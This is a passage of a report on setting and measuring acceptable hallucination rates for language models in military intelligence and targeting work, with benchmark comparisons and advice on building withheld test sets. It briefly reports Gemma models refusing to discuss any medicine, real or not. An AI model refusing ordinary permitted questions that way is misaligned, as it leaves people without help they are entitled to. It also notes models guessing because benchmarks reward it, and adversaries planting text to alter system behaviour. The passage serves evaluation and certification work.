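| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

The standard also grades environmental damage. For hazards that engineers have not eliminated, it sets five levels of probability: frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable. A matrix combines severity with probability to give a high, serious, medium or low risk. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is occasional or more likely, and still a medium risk if it is improbable. A negligible hazard is never more than a medium risk.

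Applied to three uses of a language model, the categories might produce these tiers.

| Use | Worst credible result of a false claim | Severity | Checks before harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative drafting | Wasted work or a wrong payment | Negligible or marginal | An author who knows the subject | 1 |
| Intelligence summary | A patrol walks into an ambush | Catastrophic | Review, other sources, a staff decision | 2 |
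| Target nomination | An attack on civilians or friendly troops | Catastrophic | Approval of the target, sometimes very quick | 3 |

Errors in both the second and third tiers can kill, but the tiers differ in how likely a false claim is to cause harm. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson has also said that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. A certifier should therefore count the checks that people have time to make, which may be fewer than the procedure lists.

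The tier also has to depend on the consequences of an error, whatever the office calls the work. Olness tells GenAI.mil users to get a peer review before AI-assisted analysis changes a technical standard or helps evaluate a contractor. Both tasks are paperwork, but a false statement about a contractor could send a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to the wrong company, so the evaluation would not belong in the first tier.

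MIL-STD-882E discourages engineers from relying on failure probabilities for software, because they rarely have the historical data to estimate them. Instead, they combine the severity of the possible harm with how much control the software has. The brief writer would probably count as "influential", a category for software that informs an operator's decision. The combination determines how much analysis and testing the developer should do, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Hallucination rates are easier to estimate than most software failure rates, because testers can run a model on thousands of realistic reports and count its false claims.

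### Deriving a limit for the brief writer

The limit depends on workload, so the use statement should specify the workload too. Suppose the brigade extends the brief writer to its battalions, and the tool now produces 200 short briefs a day with 20 claims each, instead of the 20 longer briefs assumed so far. That makes 4,000 claims a day and 120,000 in 30 days. All these figures are illustrative.

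Most of the claims don't matter much. If a brief says a patrol returned at 14:10 when it returned at 14:20, nobody is likely to do anything differently. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are consequential, meaning a false one could change where the brigade sends people or what it fires at. That leaves 6,000 consequential claims in 30 days.

Suppose also that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the false ones, so that 20 per cent get through, and that the staff will tolerate one uncaught consequential falsehood in 30 days. If *p* is the hallucination rate, the number that get through is 6,000 × *p* × 0.2, and the requirement is

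6,000 × *p* × 0.2 ≤ 1

so *p* can be at most 1 in 1,200, or about 0.083 per cent. The limit of one false claim in a hundred, which served as an example earlier, would let through 12 consequential falsehoods in the same period.

Here *p* is the rate in delivered output, after automatic mitigations and before a person reviews the brief. If a filter removes nine out of ten false claims, the system can pass even if the model behind it hallucinates at roughly ten times the limit, about 0.83 per cent. Testers must not measure the rate after human review and then also apply the 80 per cent, because that would count the effect of review twice.

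The calculation also assumes that consequential claims are false as often as the rest, which may well be wrong. If the model misstated consequential facts such as grid references three times as often as other facts, an overall rate of 0.083 per cent would mean a rate of about 0.23 per cent for consequential claims, and nearly three falsehoods would get through in 30 days. It is safer to apply the limit to consequential claims separately.

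If errors occur independently, a system exactly at the limit, averaging one consequential falsehood every 30 days, would let through two or more in about a quarter of all 30-day periods. A staff that wanted to be 95 per cent sure of no more than one in a given period would need a limit of about 1 in 3,400.

Even then, the tolerance may look generous to a safety engineer. One uncaught falsehood every 30 days comes to about 61 over five years. If one in a thousand of those led to a death, the chance of a death in that period would be about 6 per cent. The example figures in the appendix to MIL-STD-882E class that chance as "probable", and a probable catastrophic result is a high risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a high risk needs acceptance from the service's acquisition executive, who ranks well above a brigade commander or a programme manager. The staff may therefore not have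 the authority to accept the error rate it considers tolerable.

### Which assumption matters most

| Change to one assumption | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,200 (0.083%) |
| Twice as many briefs | 1 in 2,400 (0.042%) |
| 10% of claims are consequential | 1 in 2,400 (0.042%) |
| Reviewers catch 95% | 1 in 300 (0.33%) |
| Reviewers catch 50% | 1 in 3,000 (0.033%) |
| Reviewers catch none | 1 in 6,000 (0.017%) |
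| One uncaught falsehood tolerated a year | 1 in 14,600 (0.007%) |

The tolerance, in the last row, affects the limit most, but the staff chooses it and can make it as strict as it likes. Among the facts that somebody could get wrong, the reviewers' catch rate matters most. The limit is twenty times looser if reviewers catch 95 per cent than if they catch nothing. Small errors in estimating the catch rate matter too. If reviewers catch 70 per cent instead of 80, the share that gets through rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the limit tightens by a third, as it would if the number of briefs grew by half.

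The catch rate is also the figure an army is most likely to guess. The 80 per cent used here is a guess, and only a trial with real officers could replace it. It would also fall short of the lowest of the four Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to grade protective functions such as an automatic shutdown. That level, as reproduced by Khlaaf and West, allows the function to fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, while a reviewer with an 80 per cent catch rate would miss 20 per cent of false claims.

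If testers measured a hallucination rate of 0.3 per cent, a programme under pressure to field the brief writer could declare that reviewers catch 95 per cent of hallucinations instead of fixing the model. The certifying body should therefore assume a catch rate of zero unless the army has measured one on the users and workload in the use statement.

### Five nines and human performance

Some people would take a limit from elsewhere instead of deriving one. The best-known candidate comes from Martell, who said of language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, "I need five nines of correctness", meaning 99.999 per cent, as VentureBeat reported. For the brief writer, five nines would mean one false claim in 100,000, about 83 times stricter than the derived limit. A consequential falsehood would then go uncaught roughly once every seven years.

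Martell, though, was describing a soldier in the field who asks how to set up unfamiliar equipment, connects the wrong parts and causes an explosion. The soldier doesn't know the answer, so he is unlikely to catch an error, and nearly every step is consequential. If the instructions have 40 steps, about one set in 30 would contain a false step at the brief writer's limit, compared with one in 2,500 at five nines. Martell's demand for five nines is reasonable for that soldier. People who quote it as a general standard for military AI leave out that, in the same talk, he asked for acceptability conditions for different use cases, with metrics for accuracy and hallucination.

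The other common standard is human performance. Staff officers also misread reports. If one in 200 claims in their briefs were false, an army that rejected a system with one false claim in 1,000 would be keeping the less accurate option. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team went further, telling Manson that "The machine can't be worse than a human". He was talking about friendly fire and an algorithm's ability to recognise patterns that people had missed.

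The 2024 Maven results are evidence against such a broad claim. Maven was correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. War on the Rocks attributes these figures to evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and describes them as results for identifying "objects". The Kyiv Independent credits them to Bloomberg, which appears to have published them first, and reports that the object was a tank and that Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow. The comparison now circulates as a general measure of Maven's accuracy, although it was originally about identifying tanks.

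War on the Rocks reports that no newer public data are known, and image-recognition results can't be used to set a hallucination limit for a language model anyway. The figures still show that a comparison with people depends heavily on conditions, since an average over all weather would have been of little use to a unit in a snowy region.

Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a risk threshold altogether. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, and writers on autonomous driving have already shown that flawed comparisons with humans can excuse unreliable machines. The argument is persuasive for setting the acceptable error rate itself. A model can state a wrong grid reference as confidently as a right one, whereas an officer who is unsure tends to say so or ask the patrol. A single model can also repeat the same kind of mistake in every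 headquarters that uses it, while fifty officers would make more varied errors.

But the human rate is still worth measuring, because it shows what the army gives up by refusing the system. If officers produce more consequential falsehoods than the limit allows, the army's present process is also too dangerous, and it might temporarily field a system that misses the limit but does better than the officers. It should then record this as an exception, alongside the measured human rate, rather than loosen the limit, which would hide the decision.

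### Can any rate of false targeting information be acceptable?

Many people will object to doing this arithmetic about targets at all. A limit of one false claim in 1,200 seems to authorise a certain number of wrongful deaths in advance. An officer who knows that the system has passed could also treat a false nomination as part of the agreed allowance. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and meeting an average error rate doesn't fulfil that duty in any particular attack.

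The usual reply is that an army that fields a language model without setting a limit has accepted whatever error rate the model happens to have. Khlaaf and West argue that when thresholds are missing, arbitrary ones are implicitly accepted, and that people with an interest in selling and deploying the systems determine them. Modern targeting involves so many nominations that small differences in the error rate matter. Suppose each of 5,000 nominations a day depended on one claim from a language model. At the brief writer's limit, about four of those claims would be false every day. At five nines, there would be one false claim every 20 days.

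The reply is a good argument against leaving the acceptable error rate blank, but it doesn't establish that every use has one. Someone who believes that no achievable rate is good enough for target nomination can list it among the certificate's excluded uses. That is a stronger rule than requiring an error rate of zero, because testers can never show that a rate is exactly zero, and an army that required it would either field nothing or quietly ignore the requirement.

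On who should choose the tolerance, Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a founder of risk analysis. He held that in a democracy technologists should only quantify the risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For the brief writer, this would mean that testers measure *p* and the catch rate, while an accountable official sets the limit of one falsehood in 30 days and signs for it. The vendor should have no say in that limit. For target nomination, where the people at risk include civilians who cannot influence the army's decisions, there is a good case for requiring a minister or a legislature to approve the tolerance and publish it.

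## What public hallucination tests measure

A vendor selling the brief writer would probably offer benchmark scores as evidence, and Vought's procurement rules let agencies ask for them. Public hallucination tests measure four kinds of failure: misremembering facts, departing from a supplied document, putting false claims into long answers, and describing things that don't exist. A good score on one kind is weak evidence of how a system will do on the others, and tests that report a "hallucination rate" don't all calculate it the same way.

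### Recalling facts from memory

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions with one right answer each, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The model being tested gets no documents, and a judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google DeepMind researchers later produced SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions.

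Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran four leading models on the original SimpleQA in February 2026 and published the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The last two columns below are calculated from those scores and may be off by up to a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
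| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, runs a harder test of the same kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, which an automated agent writes from authoritative sources. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, and the main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

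In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

For 2026 models, the website Live in the Future lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and vendors have since released newer models. The rate for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean that 86 per cent of its answers were wrong.

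### Three rates from one set of answers

Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, divides by the number of questions the model attempted. Kalai and colleagues divide by the total number of questions. Their SimpleQA results for two smaller OpenAI models show how much the choice of denominator affects the score.

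| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 21% | 77% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

A certificate needs to report wrong answers as a share of questions attempted, because that measure is closest to the share of delivered claims that are hallucinated. GPT-5-mini's vendor could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 21 per cent, even though an officer reading the model's answers would find more than half of them wrong.

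The AA-Omniscience rates can mislead in the same way. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate of 26 per cent is about a third of the 81 per cent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but an answer from Haiku is no more likely to be right. Haiku answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly, against 39 per cent for GPT-5. Combined with the rates, that gives about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions for Haiku and 49 for GPT-5. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 58 per cent of Haiku's answers and 56 per cent of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku does decline far more often when it can't answer correctly, which is valuable.

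### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models helps hallucination persist. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin with a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage. They reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce the errors and a model can always avoid one by saying that it doesn't know.

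Most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model scores higher on average by guessing. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some credit, but perhaps less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

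Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its average score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost one point, 0.75 makes it cost three, and 0.9 makes it cost nine. (The 2025 paper misprints the cost at 0.75 as two, although its formula gives three.)

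The two small OpenAI models swap places under this rule. With right-or-wrong scoring, o4-mini wins by 20.6 points to 16.0 per hundred questions. With three points off for each error, the totals are:

- GPT-5-mini: 16.0 − 3 × 20.8 = −46.4
- o4-mini: 20.6 − 3 × 76.8 = −209.8

GPT-5-mini comes out ahead at any penalty above about 0.08 points. Both models do worse than one that declines every question.

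That calculation applies the penalty afterwards, to answers from models whose instructions didn't mention it. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust. When they added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions. Its share of correct answers rose to 21.8 per cent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent, and its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent. Because one instruction can change the error rate this much, a hallucination certificate would have to specify the system's instructions as well as its model.

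Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't make it cautious enough, though. The four leading models generally declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but they were still overconfident, and all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points.

Some testers have partly followed Kalai and colleagues' recommendation. Jackson and colleagues cite their argument and subtract one point for each error. Kalai and colleagues also point to a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses the same penalty. But both penalties apply within tests of factual knowledge, whereas Kalai and colleagues would rather change the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on.

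Tests that state a confidence threshold have several acknowledged limits. People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so these tests are less realistic. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, and sorting answers into three categories leaves no room for "probably" or "I would guess". The first two limits matter less to an army, which can derive the threshold from the use statement and write it into the brief writer's standing instructions.

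The thresholds in these experiments are much too lenient for the brief writer. Even with a penalty of nine points per error, a model scores best by stating a claim to which it assigns a 9 per cent chance of being false. The limit derived for consequential claims was one false claim in 1,200. If a model's confidence estimates were accurate, a penalty of 1,199 points would keep it within that limit, but the model might also leave half the patrol report out of the brief, because a summariser abstains by omitting claims.

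### Staying faithful to a supplied document

The brief writer works from field reports, so a certifier can learn more about it from tests of faithfulness than from tests of memory. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarise news articles and a purpose-built judge model looks for statements that the article doesn't support. Bang and colleagues report that in December 2024 GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent, Llama-3.1-405B 3.9 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6 per cent. They considered the test close to saturated for the best models, meaning that it had little room left to distinguish between them.

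Those rates measure the share of summaries that are faulty. If each summary contained, say, five claims, a rate of 1.5 per cent would mean that at least 0.3 per cent of claims were faulty. That is more than three times the brief writer's limit, and the source texts were news stories that professional journalists wrote in full sentences.

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, uses longer documents and stricter marking. It has 1,719 tasks, about half of them private, and each gives the model a document with an instruction to answer only from it. Several judge models check the response, which fails if it doesn't address the request or if any part lacks support. The score is therefore the share of whole responses that pass, and a certifier has to convert it before comparing it with a limit on the rate of false claims. If errors were independent, a system at the limit of one false claim in 1,200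 would produce a fully supported 20-claim brief about 98 per cent of the time. A score of about 82 per cent on briefs of that length would correspond to one false claim in 100, which is twelve times the limit.

Both tests assume that the source document is trustworthy. FaithEval, a set of about 4,900 questions that Bang and colleagues recommend, uses documents that omit the answer, contradict one another or conflict with common knowledge. Bang and colleagues report that models often fall back on what they learned in training when a document conflicts with it, and that newer models aren't necessarily more faithful to the document. This matters for field reports, which are often written to report a change. If a patrol reports that a well-known bridge is gone, a model with this weakness might write a brief that says the bridge is still there.

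### Checking long answers claim by claim

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the public measure closest to the hallucination rate that would appear on a certificate. The method has a model write short biographies, splits each one into small factual statements and checks them against Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports.

LongWiki, one of the tasks in HalluLens, applies the same approach to 250 questions that need at least a paragraph to answer. A judge model extracts the claims and compares each with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. The share of claims supported ranged from 38 per cent for Mistral-Nemo to 71 per cent for GPT-4o. Some unsupported claims may be true, since the passage that supports them may not be among the five.

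Measuring only the share of claims that are supported would favour a model that wrote one safe sentence and stopped. Bang and colleagues therefore also measure recall, here the number of supported claims out of a target of 32, and combine the two in a single score called F1.

The combined score can rank models in the opposite order to the one a certifier cares about. Suppose one model writes eight claims, all supported, for a recall of 25 per cent and an F1 score of 40 per cent. Another writes 40 claims, of which 24 are supported, for a recall of 75 per cent and an F1 score of about 67 per cent. The second model ranks higher despite its 16 unsupported claims. A vendor that quoted only the F1 score would conceal this, so a certifier should ask for the share of supported claims.

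### HalluLens in the Pentagon debate

War on the Rocks cited HalluLens in the debate over military AI, reporting that "frontier models" hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries and invent answers about nonexistent entities up to 94 per cent of the time. The numbers are in the HalluLens paper, but the description of them is partly wrong.

The first range comes from PreciseWikiQA. For each run, a language model writes 5,000 new short-answer questions from Wikipedia pages that vary from obscure to well known. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the automatically generated reference answers and found that 97.2 per cent were correct. Because Wikipedia is almost certainly in the models' training data, Bang and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a model's failure to reproduce information from its training.

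The test covered 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate, 26.84 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B the highest, 85.22 per cent. These rates count only the questions each model attempted, and Llama-3.1-405B refused 57 per cent of all questions. It gave false answers to only about 12 per cent of the full set, where the range across the 13 models was roughly 8 to 75 per cent.

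The figure for nonexistent entities comes from a task with two parts. In one, testers swap words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 names that belong to nothing. In the other, language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO, and a web search confirms that they don't exist. A model fails if its answer treats the thing as real. The 94 per cent is Mistral-7B's failure rate on the swapped names, and its rate on the invented businesses, events and products was 78 per cent.

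Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were small open models, not frontier models. Each has about seven billion parameters, while the largest model in the test has 405 billion. The three commercial models, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3, wrongly answered 45 to 56 per cent of the short questions they attempted. They failed on 60 to 69 per cent of the swapped names and 10 to 19 per cent of the other inventions. Even without the more dramatic figures, these results are poor enough to support War on the Rocks' main point that reliability varies enormously by task.

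Even the failure rates on invented names need some interpretation. Claude often hedged, for example by describing a nonexistent plant and then adding that it could say nothing more with confidence, but these answers still counted as failures. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, which lowered their failure rates without showing that they could recognise a fake.

Researchers have continued to use the benchmark, mostly to study hallucination detection. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses it to test detection methods, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses all three of its tasks to examine whether measures of a model's uncertainty track its errors. No HalluLens scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026, so the quoted range does not show what those models would score.

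One comparison in the old results still matters for an army that wants new models within 30 days of release. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of Llama-3.1-70B of the same size, answered 40 per cent of the short questions correctly, up from 30 per cent. But it also refused far fewer questions, and its wrong answers rose from about 18 to 40 per cent of all questions. Its average failure rate on nonexistent entities rose from 24 to 41 per cent, and a buyer who looked only at correct answers would have missed both increases.

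### Why a low score does not settle a military certificate

The results that Bang and colleagues collected show how little one test can say about another.

| Model | Wrong answers to short questions attempted | Unsupported claims in long answers | Nonexistent entities treated as real | Hallucination rate in news summaries, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 29% | 42% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 27% | 43% | 7% | 3.9% |
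| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 48% | 41% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 55% | 13% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of these four in news summaries and of all 13 models in long answers, but it came tenth on nonexistent entities. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the table, came second on that task, although it refused 83 per cent of the short questions and answered only 9 per cent correctly. An army choosing a summariser from this table would reasonably prefer GPT-4o. An army that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about unfamiliar equipment should have preferred Llama-3.1-405B, because a garbled designation might refer to something that doesn't exist.

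Results also vary by subject. Models from three companies led the six AA-Omniscience domains, none of which is military. In HalluLens, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on obscure topics than on well-known ones. A minor enemy radar or a village whose name has three spellings is likely to be obscure, so an average score over encyclopedia pages could make a model look safer than it would be in a headquarters.

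Contamination is also a problem, because anyone can download SimpleQA's questions and answers, and a developer may train on them unintentionally. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA, an older and much-cited test, had lost much of its value partly for this reason, and that some of its official answers were wrong. Keeping questions private helps, as does writing new ones for each run, as HalluLens does. But a developer could still train a model especially heavily on Wikipedia, which would raise its scores without improving how it handles field reports.

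None of these public tests uses operational documents. A field report may contain abbreviations, grid references, times in two zones and sentences typed under fire. Models may handle such material better or worse than news articles, and only testing them on it can show which. Artificial Analysis also tests models without tools or documents, while the brief writer combines a model with retrieval software, instructions and filters, any of which could change the hallucination rate.

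Public scores can still save a certifier some work. If ten models are available and the army can mark only three models' output, it could sensibly choose the three by their results on long-document faithfulness. GPT-5.5's 86 per cent on AA-Omniscience would be a poor reason to exclude it, because that test measures what a model does when it doesn't know an answer and has nothing to read. The brief writer always has the patrol's report.

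## Building a test set for a military task

No public benchmark contains a brigade's field reports, so an army that wants a hallucination rate for the brief writer has to build its own test set. Testers sample real inputs from the intended use, determine which claims those inputs support, add hard cases, keep the set from the developer, and replace items as they age.

### Sampling real reports

The brief writer condenses 12 hours of reports at a time, so each sample should be a 12-hour window with every report in it. With sixty reports, a model can easily attribute one patrol's trucks to another patrol, a mistake it can't make when it receives a single patrol report.

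Testers would divide the brigade's archive by whatever is likely to affect the error rate, such as busy and quiet periods or the battalion that wrote the reports, and then draw windows at random from each part. They should keep the typing errors and duplicates. If a clerk removes the unreadable reports first, the test will measure the error rate on cleaner reports than the staff works with.

An army at peace may have few suitable reports from operations. Exercises are the next best source, and synthetic reports come last. The Department of Defense manual allows real data, synthetic data or both, as long as test plans make clear which is which. Synthetic reports may well make the test easier, because a language model tends to write patrol reports in complete sentences and put the time, place and direction where a reader expects them.

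The model that writes the test questions also affects the results. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on military law and ethics, used equal shares of questions written by Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The GPT questions drew the most wrong answers and the Gemini questions the fewest. A tester can check whether synthetic reports are too easy by running the brief writer on matched real and synthetic windows. If it hallucinates on 0.1 per cent of claims from the synthetic windows and 0.4 per cent from the real ones (illustrative figures), the synthetic windows are too easy to support a certificate.

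### Fixing the ground truth

For each window, two analysts separately list each fact stated in the reports and the number of the report it came from. A third analyst settles their differences to produce the answer key.

Ground truth in intelligence is often uncertain, but this is less of an obstacle when testing a summariser, because the key records only what the reports support. The key has to preserve any doubt the reports express. If a patrol wrote that the trucks were "probably" carrying ammunition, the key should keep that word, because a brief that drops it presents a guess as a fact. If two patrols disagree about whether a bridge is standing, the key should record the disagreement.

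Test designers often remove such doubts. Johns and colleagues discarded questions when reviewers disagreed about the answer. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tactical decisions based on 136 episodes from wars since 1945, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to resolve conflicts between historical sources before human experts reviewed the scenarios. Removing doubts makes sense for a quiz, which needs one right answer. In a test of the brief writer, though, discarding ambiguous reports would remove the ones it is most likely to misstate, and if a language model settled the answer key, the test would partly measure agreement with that model. An auditor can detect whether too much ambiguity was removed by asking how often the two analysts first disagreed and what happened to those items.

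Uncertainty is a much bigger problem for a chatbot that answers from memory. The right answer to a question about an enemy missile's range is an intelligence estimate with a confidence level, and analysts may revise it next month. The answer key has to include the estimate, its confidence level and its date, and testers have to retire the question when the estimate changes. Exercises help because umpires can log where every vehicle was, but no such log exists for an adversary's intentions. If testers can't write an answer key for a use, they can't measure the system's hallucination rate in that use, and the certificate should exclude it.

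### Hard cases for the brief writer

A random sample may contain few of the inputs that cause the most trouble, so testers add some deliberately.

| Hard case | Example | Fault in the brief | How a tester notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question the reports do not answer | The brief's template has a line for enemy fuel stocks, but no report mentions fuel | A fuel figure | The key has no entry for fuel |
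| Two reports that conflict | One patrol has the bridge standing at 06:00, another has it destroyed at 05:50 | "The bridge is standing", as settled fact | The key records both versions |
| A unit that does not exist | A report names a bridging company that testers made up | The company's parent regiment or equipment | No report gives those details, and there are none to know |
| Garbled or missing text | A grid reference has lost two digits | A complete grid reference | The marker compares it with the damaged report |
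| Jargon and abbreviations | "1 x truck NMC", meaning not mission capable | A destroyed truck | A glossary, or a marker who has served in such a unit |
| A foreign-language source | An allied liaison officer files a report in Polish | A mistranslated fact | A linguist translated the report before the test |
| A planted false report | Testers write that the enemy has left a village | "Several patrols confirm" the withdrawal | The key shows only one report behind the claim |

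Testers need to decide in advance how to mark some of these cases. A brief that accurately repeats the planted report and attributes it does not contain a hallucination, but testers should count such briefs separately. In the bridge example, "one patrol reports the bridge standing" is a supported claim, and leaving out the other patrol's report is an omission. Stating as fact that the bridge is standing is a claim the reports don't support.

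If testers created the garbled grid reference by damaging a clean report and then mark the brief against the original, a lucky guess will look correct. The brief writer saw only the damaged version, so any digits it restored are unsupported even if they are right. The use statement covers only reports in English, so the brief should flag the Polish report for a linguist. Any claim taken from that report breaches the limits on use, even if the translation is perfect.

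An adversary may also try to deceive the system with false reports or with text intended to change how it behaves. Security specialists should design the tests for this and keep the details out of the published method. The hallucination markers can still mark the resulting briefs as usual.

There is some evidence that conflicting reports do more damage than missing ones. Li and colleagues tested nine models on their scenarios and scored each decision from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, scored 0.84 with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 when they deleted 40 per cent of the sentences, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with contradictory reports. Given conflicting reports, the models tended to follow one version and ignore the other. With information missing, they often relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers, instead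 of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification.

These scores measure the choice of targets, forces and timing, and the protection of friendly troops, not the number of false statements. The paper's dates are also odd, because Li and colleagues say they ran all the tests in January and February 2026, but one of the nine models, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out in March. The results are a good reason to include conflicts of varying severity in a test set, but they are unlikely to predict the brief writer's error rate well.

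Testers must keep the added hard cases apart from the random sample when they calculate the rate. Suppose the brief writer makes 9 false claims in 9,000 (0.1 per cent) from randomly sampled windows and 40 in 1,000 (4 per cent) from hard cases. The pooled rate of 0.49 per cent would be accurate only for a headquarters where a tenth of all claims came from such hard cases. Testers should compare the random sample's rate with the certificate's limit, because conflicts and garbled text turn up in that sample as often as they do in real work.

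### Keeping the set from the developer

The Department of Defense manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, but its data rules, which separate four kinds of data, are a good starting point for withholding a test set.

| Data | Rule in the manual | Equivalent for the brief writer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it, and nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Mostly text that only the model's vendor has seen, plus anything the contractor added |
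| Validation | It comes from the same population as the training data, and developers use it to tune the model | Sample reports with which the contractor adjusts the instructions, retrieval software and filters |
| Test | Developers and testers share it, so that both evaluate the model consistently | Marked example windows, which also let both sides settle what the marking rules mean |
| Independent test | It has no item in common with the other three, and developers never see it | The windows that produce the hallucination rate |

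The government cannot check whether the independent set overlaps with the training data, because it has not seen the training data. Testers can reduce the risk of overlap by using reports written after training ended, though they have to trust the vendor for that date. Reports that have never left a closed military network are safer still.

Testers can also check for memorisation. Li and colleagues gave models the opening of each scenario and checked whether the continuation closely matched the historical record. They then ran a statistical test on the openly published models. The test needs detailed internal probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide. They discarded any scenario that failed either check. Passing is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a scenario, since a model can learn from a document without being able to reproduce it.

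The manual requires the independent set to include both familiar material and "out-of-distribution" cases, meaning examples unlike those in the training data. When a language model has been trained on unknown text, nobody outside the vendor can say with confidence which examples are unfamiliar to it. The army can still count a case as unfamiliar if it differs from the reports it gave the contractor. If the contractor tuned the brief writer on one battalion's reports from a desert exercise, the independent set should include another battalion's reports from a city in winter. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test data is to the training data and how well it matches the operational environment, but only the second measurement is possible here.

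Li and colleagues also replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with generic labels to make historical battles harder to recognise. Doing this would spoil a test of the brief writer, because a model's memory of a well-known bridge can't override a patrol's report if the report calls it "Bridge A".

Under the manual, the programme manager works with the test organisations to establish a "trusted agent", who helps build and maintain the test data. The test organisations, with the agent's help, then withhold the independent set. The manual doesn't require the agent to be independent of the programme, whose manager usually wants the system fielded. A certification scheme should require that independence.

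Running the test can expose the test set. If the brief writer sends each window to a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives a copy of the questions. The army would need to run the model on servers it controls, or at least forbid the vendor to keep the windows or train on them. A tester could detect a leak by comparing results on windows already used in testing with results on unused ones from the same units and period. A much lower hallucination rate on the used windows would suggest that somebody had tuned the system to them.

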